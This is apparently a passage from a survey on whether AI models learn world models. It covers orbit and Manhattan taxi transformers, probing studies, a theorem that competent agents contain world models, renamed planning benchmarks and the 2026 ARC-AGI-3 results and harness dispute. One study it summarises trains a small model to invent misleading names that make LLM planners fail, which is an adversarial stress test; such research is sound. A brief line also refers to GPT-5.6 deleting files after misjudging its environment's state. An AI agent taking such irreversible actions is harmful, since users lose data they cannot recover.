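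The study's more general test measures a model's inductive bias, its tendency to learn some rules over others when many rules fit a few examples. The researchers made 100 small datasets whose labels depended only on the true state, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each. A model that represents the state should give matching answers to inputs that share a state and should usually distinguish inputs that don't, but the orbit model often did neither.

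In Othello, a transformer made legal moves more than 99% of the time but tended to confuse different boards that allowed the same next moves. On a scale where 1 means perfect separation, it scored 0.46 for such pairs and 0.63 for other pairs of different boards. Knowing which moves are legal is enough to predict the next token, so training did little to make the model distinguish these boards. Still, when fine-tuned to say which colour had more pieces, the model was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for a copy without the earlier training. The OthelloGPT work showed that researchers can read the board from such a network's activations, but the network may not use that information when it learns a new task.

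*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) traces the orbit result to design choices. The original model received positions as thousands of separate tokens, so before training it treated neighbouring positions as unrelated. When a transformer was given a smoother representation of space and could see only the last few positions, it learned a Newtonian model based on forces. When it could see a longer history, it instead learned a geometric description of the whole orbit, as Kepler had. Transformers can therefore learn the underlying rule, but accurate prediction alone doesn't ensure that they will.

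### Finding a way through Manhattan

An earlier study, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024), tested what happens when someone overrules a model's choices. The researchers trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions between taxi pick-up and drop-off points in Manhattan, a network of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One model learned from shortest paths and another from random walks. Nearly every turn the models predicted was legal, and the model trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path for 97% of new trips.

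The researchers then tested whether the models treated two different routes to the same intersection as equivalent when the destination was the same. The shortest-path model scored 0.10 out of 1 and the random-walk model scored 0.50. The researchers also drew the street map implied by the random-walk model's directions, and it had streets that pointed in impossible directions and crossed over others.

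They also replaced some of the models' moves with random legal ones to simulate detours. The table gives the percentage of trips that stayed on real streets and reached their destination.

| Share of moves replaced | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on shortest paths | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained on random walks | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

A detour is an imposed action, but the shortest-path records contained only moves that someone would choose to reach the destination quickly, so they contained no examples of recovering from a bad move. Random walks include many bad moves. They resemble a medical trial that assigns treatment by coin toss. Because the severity of a patient's illness doesn't influence who is treated in such a trial, the probability of recovery among patients observed to receive the treatment matches the probability of recovery when the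 treatment is imposed.

The random-walk model was also larger and had far more data. Size doesn't explain the gap, because a third model, just as large but trained on slightly varied shortest paths, failed almost completely once 10% of its moves were replaced.

*World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) reached a different conclusion about the random-walk model's map. The researchers could identify the taxi's position from the model's internal activations with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. To check that the model used this information, they edited the activations to move the taxi's encoded position to a neighbouring intersection. The model's next move was then correct for the new position in 93% of 200 test cases, compared with none without the edit.

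Beckmann and colleagues attribute the failures to the model losing track of its position, even though its map is good. The trips used to reconstruct the map had a median of 32 moves between start and destination, compared with 9 in training. Far into a long trip, the signal for the current intersection weakened, and signals for other intersections interfered with it. Strengthening the correct signal cut the share of trips with an illegal move from 8.5% to 2.7%. In a harsher detour test, it raised the success rate only from 63.1% to 71.9%, so losing track of position may not explain all the failures there.

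The original criticism holds better for the models trained on shortest paths. In the smaller of these, the same method reliably identified only 12.7% of intersections. A larger network does not necessarily do better. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) found that adding layers to a taxi model helped substantially, while widening them hardly helped. Beckmann and colleagues trained a network of that narrow, deep design on random walks, and 96.7% of its trips stayed on real streets, compared with 91.5% for the original model, which had about 17 times as many parameters.

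An agent that understands how its environment works can still be wrong about the environment's current state, which can be as harmful as not understanding how it works. GPT-5.6 probably made this kind of mistake in the file deletions described earlier.

### How far these results apply to frontier models

The orbit and taxi models were small and trained on one kind of sequence, with no text. They show that a model can predict the next step almost perfectly while using the wrong rule, so the single-step scores in the previous section can't establish that a model has the right one. These results don't show that a frontier model lacks the right rule, since it was trained on text that states Newton's law in many forms and can write out its reasoning or run a program before it answers. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), Keyon Vafa said the question was whether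 AI systems had so far made the leap from prediction to world models, not whether they could or would.

Both studies included a small test of general-purpose language models. In the 2024 study, Vafa and colleagues gave GPT-4 puzzles about who sits where. It solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the seating completely, but scored only 0.21 out of 1 on a measure of whether it treated equivalent sets of clues alike. In the 2025 study, they gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's path and the force on it at ten points, and asked for the force at the other points. In the prompt, they described a planet orbiting the sun but called the force values "outcomes". Most of the answers were poor. All three models could surely have stated Newton's law, so they either didn't recognise that it applied or didn't apply it correctly. The test covered only five solar systems and used models from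 mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Planning problems with renamed objects test the same weakness more broadly.

### What probes find inside language models

Researchers can also look for a world model in a language model's activations by training a probe, a small classifier or regression model that estimates some fact about the situation from those activations. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), for example, uses probes to estimate an agent's position in a grid, whether it holds a key and whether a door is open. It tests the probes on states they weren't trained on, so they can't succeed by memorising particular states. Accuracy can also be a misleading score for a probe. In the planning problems of *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026), more than 90% of candidate actions are often invalid, so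 a probe that always output "invalid" would be over 90% accurate.

*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) provides evidence from ordinary language models with no special training. The models read long sequences produced by a process with hidden states. Linear probes on the models' activations could recover the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to each hidden state, given the sequence so far. To rule out the simpler explanation that the models tracked only the next token, the study compared these results with what the probes could have recovered in that case. The measurements began after 15,000 tokens, so they don't show how well a model tracks hidden states when it has just entered an unfamiliar setting.

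Activations also contain information about an agent's next action. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, with four possible moves at each step. A probe correctly predicted the next move 41.5% of the time from activations before the model reasoned and 66.5% of the time from activations afterwards. This is evidence that the model had a plan, but it could have a plan without predicting where each move would lead.

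*Causal Retention in Interactive Agents* (2026) showed Qwen2.5-7B a record of interventions on a system, then asked a yes-or-no question about what an intervention affected directly or how long its effect took. A linear probe of the model's last layer had a balanced accuracy of 0.958, where guessing would give 0.5. Its accuracy fell to 0.847 with new names and to 0.583 when the delays changed. A separate method that stored the tested evidence explicitly scored 1.0 in all three tests, so the record contained the answer. The drop might reflect a limitation of the probe, which was trained on the original cases, but it suggests that what the model encoded was partly specific to those cases.

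A probe can show that a model's activations contain information, but not that the model uses it. In the taxi study, a probe identified the current intersection from the shortest-path model's activations 91% of the time, yet most of that model's trips failed when one move in ten was replaced. Editing the activations and observing the effect, as Beckmann and colleagues did, gives stronger evidence that a model uses the information.

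### The argument that competent agents must have a world model

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent which succeeds at enough different multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, however it was trained. The paper also shows how to extract that model from the agent's choices alone.

The idea is similar to inferring a person's beliefs from their bets. Suppose pressing a lever opens a door with some unknown probability. With its first action, the agent commits to one of two goals, having the door open at most k times in 100 presses or having it open more than k times. A competent agent chooses the goal that is more likely to succeed. If it chooses the second goal when k is below about 30 and the first when k is higher, we can infer from its choices that the door opens on roughly 30% of presses.

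The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states and fixed transition probabilities, in which every state can be reached from every other. The agent sees the full state and doesn't choose at random. Goals are sequences of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal in the set, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, so δ measures how far it falls short. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and P̂ is the estimate extracted from the agent, then:

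|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The error shrinks as the agent handles longer goals or fails less often. With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound is 0.24 for goals of 11 subgoals and 0.07 for goals of 101. When n = 1, the bound gives no useful limit. Richens and colleagues separately prove that an agent can be optimal at goals that depend only on the next state without its choices revealing anything about the transition probabilities.

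*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random and see only part of the state. An agent that chooses at random must have δ below one half, and its choices reveal the transition probabilities less precisely. The paper also shows that competence at a much smaller set of goals is enough.

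These results weaken the claim that a system trained only to choose good actions can do without a world model. They also concern imposed actions, because the agent has to succeed by acting. They therefore don't apply to a system that has only predicted other people's actions and their results.

But a developer can't use the theorem alone to certify a particular language model, because it assumes competence across a whole family of goals. The developer would first have to establish that competence, and success on a benchmark shows it for only some of those goals. An agent may also contain a model of its environment without using it to plan.

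The bound is loose for rare events. If an action leads to disaster once in a thousand times, then with n = 101 and δ = 0.1 the permitted error is 0.0047, nearly five times the true probability. An agent could therefore meet the theorem's premises while treating the disaster as impossible. The theorem also requires that every state be reachable from every other, which excludes irreversible actions. If an agent deletes the only copy of a file, no sequence of actions will bring it back, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover this kind of mistake.

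Finally, the goals may vary while the environment stays the same. Richens and colleagues argue that adapting to a new environment requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals, including knowledge of which of two related variables causes the other. An agent could therefore have an accurate model of one computer system and still mispredict the effects of its actions in another that follows different rules.

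## Planning when the familiar names are removed

If a language model relies on familiar words to predict what actions do, it should perform worse when researchers replace only those words. Formal planning problems are a good way to test this because researchers can write out every rule and a program can check every answer.

### A planning problem with three blocks

Blocksworld is a standard planning problem in which one hand rearranges blocks on a table. Suppose block C sits on block A, and block B stands alone. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C.

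The hand can pick up a block from the table, put it down on the table, stack it on another block, or unstack it from one. Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must be true beforehand, and effects, which are facts it makes true or false. For example, to pick up a block, the hand must be empty, and the block must be on the table and clear (with nothing on top of it). Afterwards, the hand holds the block.

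If the state s is the set of facts that are currently true, the transition function is:

T(s, a) = (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a), provided that pre(a) ⊆ s

Here pre(a) contains the action's preconditions, del(a) the facts it makes false, and add(a) the facts it makes true. A plan is valid if every action's preconditions hold immediately before that action and the final state includes the goal. The shortest valid plan for the three blocks has six steps.

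| Step | Action | Preconditions | Main effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | C on A, C clear, hand empty | Hand holds C, A clear |
| 2 | Put down C | Hand holds C | C on table and clear, hand empty |
| 3 | Pick up B | B on table, B clear, hand empty | Hand holds B |
| 4 | Stack B on C | Hand holds B, C clear | B on C and clear, hand empty |
| 5 | Pick up A | A on table, A clear, hand empty | Hand holds A |
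| 6 | Stack A on B | Hand holds A, B clear | A on B, hand empty |

One wrong prediction can ruin the plan. A model that fails to predict that the hand still holds C after step 1 might try to pick up B next, which is impossible. An action can also be legal but unhelpful. If the hand puts A on B first, it must later take A off again to move B. The planner therefore has to track the state after every action and choose a good order.

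### The same problem in other words

Obfuscation replaces the meaningful names in a problem with meaningless ones. "Pick up" might become "xk4", "clear" might become "r9w", and block A might become "q2z". Under the rules, xk4 would then work on q2z only if r9w is true of q2z, among other conditions. The links between actions and facts stay the same. Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022) point out in *PlanBench* that the two versions are therefore identical to a standard planner, a program that searches for plans using only these links.

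Some versions use misleading words instead of random strings. In an example from *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024), "pick up" becomes "attack", and "my hand is empty" becomes "there is harmony". Researchers call this version Mystery Blocksworld.

Early language models failed almost completely when the familiar names were replaced with misleading or random ones. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 Blocksworld problems with ordinary names, 1 with misleading names and none with random names. It concludes that the successes probably came from pattern matching, since a model that was reasoning should still solve the problems after the names change.

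GPT-4 also predicted consequences poorly when the ordinary names were kept. In a 2023 version of PlanBench, Valmeekam and colleagues gave it a starting state and a sequence of actions, and it described the resulting state correctly in 191 of 600 cases. Its trouble with planning therefore included predicting the effects of actions as well as choosing among them.

Some of these errors were avoidable. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025), Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues had models from October 2024 check the preconditions of each action in their own plans, work out each resulting state and revise the plans. Gemini 1.5 Pro's score on Blocksworld with ordinary names rose from 49.8% to 89.3%. But in September 2024, *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* found that models without reasoning training did as badly on Mystery Blocksworld, which removes the familiar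 names, as when the benchmark first appeared.

### Frontier models against specialised planners

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) ran a much harder test in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, and later extended it to a model from 2026. They used eight kinds of problem, called domains, from the 2023 International Planning Competition, including stacking blocks, running a lift, pushing boxes, delivering packages and coordinating planetary rovers. They generated 45 new tasks in each domain, 360 in all, so that models couldn't have seen the answers. The new Blocksworld tasks had up to 477 blocks, compared with at most 5 in PlanBench's, and some plans ran to more than 1,000 steps, compared with at most 16.

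Each model received the complete rules and the task in a formal planning language, two worked examples from other domains, and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools. A program called VAL then checked every action. A plan counted only if it was valid from start to finish, but it didn't have to be the shortest.

For comparison, the researchers ran three specialised planners, including two winners from the 2023 competition, with 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per task. They then replaced the name of every action, fact and object with a random string and tested the language models again. The table gives the number of tasks solved out of 360.

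| System | Ordinary names | Random names | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Scorpion Maidu (best planner) | 234 | 234 | 0% |

GPT-3.5 solved no problems with either the ordinary names or the replacements. Over a few model generations, scores with ordinary names rose to match the best planner, and the drop in scores from renaming became small. The general claim that language models can't plan without familiar words is therefore out of date.

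The totals combine domains with very different results. With ordinary names, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of the 45 tasks that involved making and serving sandwiches, while the best planner solved 31. On the rover tasks, Gemini solved 16 and the best planner solved 34. The language models also needed far more computing power. The planners ran on a single processor core and typically finished within seconds, whereas DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory.

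In *SafeGen-LLM* (2026), GPT-5.2 solved all 48 difficult Blocksworld tasks, while two planners with a five-minute limit solved 22 and 13. The tasks used ordinary names, so these results don't show how well GPT-5.2 plans without them.

### Recognising a problem without its names

A model can still recognise a renamed problem by its structure. Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning on the renamed tasks and found that it consistently identified four of the eight domains. For example, it recognised the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban from the grid and the way objects moved. It could then draw on whatever it had learned about Sokoban in training, even though this task was new.

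The model never identified the other four domains, so they are the better test of planning from the rules alone. Under random names it solved 134 tasks in these domains, down from 141, with losses of 4, 1, 1 and 1. In the four domains it recognised, it solved 97, down from 104. Since it lost 7 tasks in each group, recognition doesn't explain why it did so well under random names.

These comparisons are rough because each model had only one attempt per task. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved four more package-delivery tasks after renaming, which suggests that differences of a few tasks may be due to chance. A model might also recognise a domain without mentioning it in its reasoning. All eight domains come from a published competition, so the rules may have been in the training data even though the tasks were new.

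Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote substantially more reasoning on the renamed tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens, which may explain some of the remaining loss in performance.

### Renaming forty problems step by step

Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, report a smaller experiment in which renaming hurt performance much more. They gave Qwen 2.5-72B, an open model from 2024 without reasoning training, the same 40 Blocksworld problems five times, each time with a larger share of the action and fact names replaced by meaningless strings.

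| Share of names replaced | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid plans | 67.5% | 62.5% | 47.5% | 37.5% | 40.0% |

The problems and their shortest solutions were the same in every column, so differences in difficulty can't explain the fall. The model never declined to answer, but it produced more malformed actions and more actions whose preconditions didn't hold, the kind of error that comes from losing track of the state.

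The size of the 27.5-point drop is uncertain because the test used only 40 problems. The 95% confidence intervals are 52% to 80% with ordinary names and 26% to 55% with all names replaced. In a separate sample, which used different problems for the two conditions, the same model solved 30% of the ordinary problems and 35% of the renamed ones. That comparison is weaker because one set may have been easier, but it is a reason not to treat the drop as a fixed property of the model.

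The experiment shows that an older model depended heavily on wording even in small problems. This doesn't contradict the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Debnath and colleagues make no claim about how far their measurements apply to frontier models.

### Why misleading names can be worse than meaningless ones

The choice of new names greatly affects accuracy. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues, 2026) tested QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, on 300 four-block problems. The model solved 96% with ordinary names and 35% with one set of misleading names. Across different sets of new names, its accuracy ranged from 5% to 47%.

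The new names did the most harm when they were words that made sense together, such as "plant" and "harvest" or the stages of a court case. Unrelated words did less harm. Related names seem to suggest a different set of rules, which the model must keep ignoring to follow the ones in the prompt. Random strings were easier for QwQ-32B than misleading names. It recognised Blocksworld, translated the strings back to the original names, and then needed about 2,000 tokens of reasoning, compared with 15,000 to 20,000 for the misleading names.

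In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, Obadinma and Zhu (2026) searched for the most harmful names by training a small language model to propose new ones and rewarding it when another model's plans failed. A conventional solver confirmed that each renamed problem still had a solution. The table gives the success rates of two 2025 reasoning models that wrote each plan in a single attempt. In the second task, an agent on a grid must fetch a key and unlock a door.

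| Task and model | Ordinary names | Random English words | Names chosen to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, DeepSeek-R1 | 89% | 56% | 33% |
| Blocksworld, o4-mini | 92% | 44% | 40% |
| Unlocking a door, DeepSeek-R1 | 83% | 73% | 14% |
| Unlocking a door, o4-mini | 93% | 57% | 16% |

The researchers then asked DeepSeek-R1 to infer each misleading name's meaning from the task description. It recovered most of the meanings, including those of names that had made its plans fail, and its plans usually succeeded when it used its own translations. This suggests that the model often didn't work out the meanings while planning, or didn't keep to them, even though it could. A developer whose tools have confusing names might get better plans by asking the model to translate the names first.

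Extended reasoning appears to help with this translation. Kharlapenko and colleagues compared QwQ-32B's activations for the same action under different names. Early in the reasoning, the activations mostly reflected the ordinary meanings of the words. Over about the first 7,000 tokens, activations for the same action became more alike across names, while those for different actions became more distinct. Inserting the later activations early in new problems raised accuracy to as much as 43%, which is evidence that the model uses them. QwQ's base model showed a similar change when it read the same reasoning, so the ability didn't come from reasoning training alone, though that training leads the model to write the long text in which the change can happen.

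### What changes when the description changes too

A model may still recognise Blocksworld from the form of its rules, so *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) rewrites it as a puzzle about a graph, a set of nodes joined by edges. The table becomes a root node, each tower becomes a branch, and moving a block means detaching a node and attaching it elsewhere. The paper tests Gemini 3 Pro on both versions.

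One series of problems used steadily taller goal towers. With ordinary blocks, the model found the shortest possible plans for towers of more than 100 blocks. When the problems were described as graphs, it also found shortest plans, but it occasionally failed from around 90 blocks and consistently failed beyond 150. The graph version still uses words with useful meaning, such as "detach", "parent" and "leaf", so it tests a change of description more than a loss of meaning.

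The model used about 47 reasoning tokens for each step of the shortest plan, whatever the plan's length. Bohnet and colleagues take this as evidence that it simulated the problem step by step. The constant rate fits that explanation, but it would also fit a model that followed a fixed recipe and wrote out the plan several times. The researchers concede that they can't rule out that the model was repeating a learned pattern.

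### Following rules and finding them

In all these tests, the prompt lists every action with its preconditions and effects and describes the whole starting state, so the model has to apply T but doesn't have to discover it.

Current models can often predict the result of a move from formal rules. In *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026) gave models the formal rules of 35 games, a state and the players' moves. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced exactly the right next state 95.6% of the time on average, compared with 31.3% for Llama 3.3 70B. Gemini scored much higher than the prompted models in the text worlds described earlier, partly because it had the rules and partly because a formal fact has only one correct wording. Even so, small error rates matter more as plans get longer.

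Renaming therefore measures how much a model depends on wording when it has a complete and correct description of what each action does. A good score is evidence that an agent could use a strangely named tool with accurate documentation, but not that it could learn a tool's effects by trying it when the documentation is missing or wrong.

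## Learning the rules of an unfamiliar environment

An agent without documentation has to learn what its actions do by taking them. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier et al., 2026) describes a person doing this in a video game without instructions. The player suspected that drawing a yellow pattern would teleport their character, drew it, and checked where the character went. When the character later landed somewhere unexpected, the player went back over earlier moves, tried other patterns, and proposed that the character's size might affect the result.

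An agent that isn't given the rules needs the same loop. It explores until something happens, forms a hypothesis about the cause, and predicts what an action will do. If the result differs from the prediction, it revises the hypothesis. It then applies the rule it has learned to new situations. Because the agent imposes its own actions, it also avoids the confounding that can mislead a model trained on records.

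Liu and colleagues break the transition function T into mechanisms, each of which pairs a condition with an effect, much like the actions in Blocksworld. In one game, pressing left moves the player one cell if the next cell is clear, but does nothing if a solid block is there. An agent that has pressed left only in open space has learned the effect without the condition, so it will wrongly predict that the player moves when a block is in the way. To learn the condition too, the agent has to vary the circumstances as well as the actions.

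### Exploring before the test

Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, built AutumnBench to test what agents learn from free exploration. It has 43 small grid worlds, including simulations of plant growth and simple strategy games. The agent first explores a world for as long as it likes, without a score, knowing only what type of test will follow. It can move, click, wait, or reset the world to its starting state. Each world has three tests, which makes 129 tasks in all:

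- In masked-frame prediction, the agent sees a recording with parts hidden and chooses from six options what belongs in the hidden part of the last frame.
- In change detection, it acts in a version of the world where one rule changes partway through, and reports when the change first shows. A late answer earns partial credit and a premature one earns nothing.
- In planning, it has to bring part of the grid into a given arrangement, without using resets.

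A memorised winning routine is little help here, because the agent doesn't know during exploration which arrangement or which change it will face.

The researchers tested 517 people and five reasoning models from 2025: Claude 4 Sonnet, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. The human score was higher than every model's in every world and on all three kinds of test. The human score for each problem was the 80th percentile of 20 attempts by different people, which the researchers chose because many online participants made little effort. It therefore describes a composite player, and perhaps no real participant did as well overall. The models had one attempt per problem, so the comparison overstates an ordinary person's lead over them.

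The records of exploration are more informative. People reset at least once in every world, while Claude 4 Sonnet never reset in 31 of the 43. A reset lets the agent return to the same state, change one action and see what differs. People seem to have used resets this way, since they often replayed much the same sequence of actions afterward. The overlap between the actions before and after a reset, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.64 for people and between 0.19 and 0.36 for the models. The study didn't test whether making the models reset more would have raised their scores.

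In masked-frame tasks, the models also sometimes noticed that the recording contradicted a rule they had inferred while exploring, but still used that rule to choose their answer. More computing power didn't reliably help. Scores rose steadily from the cheapest model to the most expensive in 25 worlds, but not in the other 18.

### ARC-AGI-3 and its score

The best-known test of this ability is ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 games that the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell (*ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). Nobody explains the controls or the goal. The games avoid words, numbers and familiar pictures, and each has several levels that build on what the player learned in earlier ones. ARC Prize published 25 of the games and kept the rest private.

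A model's score depends on how many actions it takes, as well as on which levels it finishes:

level score = (human actions / model actions)²

The human figure is roughly the median for people who finished the level. If that is 10 actions and the model takes 100, the ratio is 0.1 and the score is 1%. A model that takes 20 actions scores 25%. In practice, ARC Prize stops a model at five times the human count, and a level finished at that limit scores 4%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking doesn't lower the score.

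Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the first is worth one fifteenth of the total and the last a third. A model that finished only the first level of every such game, as efficiently as a person, would score 6.7%. When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, the highest score was 0.5%, by Claude Opus 4.6, so models rarely did even this.

ARC Prize had ten people try each game and kept the game if at least two of them finished it. Its statement that humans can solve every game means that some people finished each one, but a typical person would not finish them all.

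### Three failures in May 2026

*Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, May 2026) describes three common failures found in 160 recorded games and the reasoning that accompanied them.

The most frequent failure was to identify what an action did locally without turning it into a general rule. In a game involving a container of paint, Claude Opus 4.7 had identified by the sixth step that one key rotated the container and another poured or dipped the paint. But it never combined the two into the rule it needed, which was to turn the container to match the target and then dip.

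Models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combinations of keys as Breakout, the arcade game in which a ball knocks out bricks, and wasted actions testing moves that made sense only in Breakout. Related names that suggested the wrong rules had a similar effect on planning.

Sometimes a model won a level with a wrong theory of the game. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions on the theory that a click teleported its character. The level was forgiving enough for this to work. The next level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but Opus 4.7 still relied on clicking, now on the theory that clicking a target would fill it, and never recovered. Its early success had reinforced a false theory, which is a reason to check why a plan worked before reusing it.

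Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a theory too early, while GPT-5.5 was more likely to mention the right idea but kept considering alternatives. In a game about mirrored movement, for example, GPT-5.5 identified the mirror effect and then went on to consider Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. Coding agents did the first pass of this analysis, and people checked the findings. Ordinary runs didn't return GPT-5.5's reasoning, so the analysis used special runs in which the model was prompted to describe its thinking.

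### The rise during 2026

Within months, newer models were scoring far higher. The table gives scores on ARC Prize's standard setup, using private games.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

ARC Prize's *Results* lists November scores of 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 100% for GPT-6.2. ARC Prize doesn't state the setup beside each score, so these scores may not be comparable with those in the table.

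Scores have not risen for every recent model. According to ARC Prize, Inkling 2 Small, released in November, scored 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3 but 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier benchmark in which a model infers a rule from a few worked examples. GPT-5.6 had a similar gap, with 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 and 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2. These models are evidently better at inferring a rule from well-chosen examples than at producing the evidence themselves over a long series of moves.

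It is harder to say whether the games were still unfamiliar by the autumn. ARC Prize believes that developers' models had been trained on many puzzles like those in its earlier benchmarks, whether deliberately or not. For instance, Gemini 3 Deep Think used the same numbers for colours as those benchmarks in its reasoning, although the prompt didn't mention the numbering. Developers could also generate games like those in ARC-AGI-3 and train models on them. The private games were designed to share few mechanics with the public ones, which makes such training less useful but doesn't rule it out.

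### The dispute over the harness

The same model can get very different scores on these games depending on its harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the conversation when it grows too long.

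In July 2026, Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders explained in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48% on the same scale.

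OpenAI argued that it trains its models to work with these settings and deploys them with the same settings in its products, so a test without them measures behavior that no user would encounter. ARC Prize argued that a single minimal harness makes models from different companies comparable, and that a generally intelligent system shouldn't need special help with a new task. It had also seen hand-built harnesses produce misleading scores. One raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another.

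ARC Prize's evidence is a stronger argument against harnesses that contain strategies for particular games than against keeping a model's own reasoning, which adds no information about the games. Another question was whether the standard harness treated companies equally. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* says a sticking point was whether ARC Prize had used an older OpenAI-style interface that lacked some features of Claude's. ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses and labels them.

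The settings determine whether an agent can retain the rules it learns. Liu and colleagues found that Astra later drifted away from 55 of the 221 rules it recognised with the standard harness, and from 4 of 132 with the Provider Adapter. The Adapter runs left less written evidence of what the model believed, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable, but the difference is in the direction OpenAI's explanation predicts. Longer thinking on each move didn't make up for the lost memory. Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7% at maximum effort in the standard harness.

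Comparing scores across harnesses exaggerates progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the Provider Adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% with the standard harness. With the standard harness for both models, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in about two months. The November scores in ARC Prize's list of results may also come from the Provider Adapter, since GPT-6's 99.95% is close to Astra's score with that harness and far above Astra's score with the standard one.

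### How many actions, and what kind

In the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a model works out a game's mechanics, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing more exploration than people even after they could finish the games. Astra kept compact notes on positions, rules and unfinished plans, in a shorthand it made up for each game.

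An agent can take few actions and still be expensive to run. Astra's run at that setting on 55 private games cost $17,332, or about $315 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. The action count still matters more than the cost when each trial is slow or risky, as it would be for an agent controlling a pump.

Action counts don't show what a player was trying to learn, so Liu and colleagues asked people to speak their thoughts aloud while playing the 25 public games. They collected 144 successful plays by 64 people and compared them with public records of models, mainly 119 successful runs with three specialised harnesses. In one of these harnesses, Schema, the model writes the game's rules as a program.

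Testing a specific hypothesis made up about 49% of information-seeking actions for both people and models. Trying something just to see what would happen, with no hypothesis, made up 40.6% of people's information-seeking actions and 10.7% of the models'. Part of this gap comes from how actions were labeled, since 35.5% of the models' actions combined several purposes and almost none of the people's did. Half of the people's plays included a rough description of a mechanism without its exact timing, such as "the enemy follows my path", compared with 14% of the models' runs.

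Humans and models drew analogies with other games about equally often, in 26% of human plays and 22% of model runs. So people also make false analogies like those ARC Prize found in models in May. One person mistook an object for a teleport pipe from the Mario games, tried it and dropped the idea. An analogy is useful or harmful depending on whether the player gives it up when the evidence goes against it.

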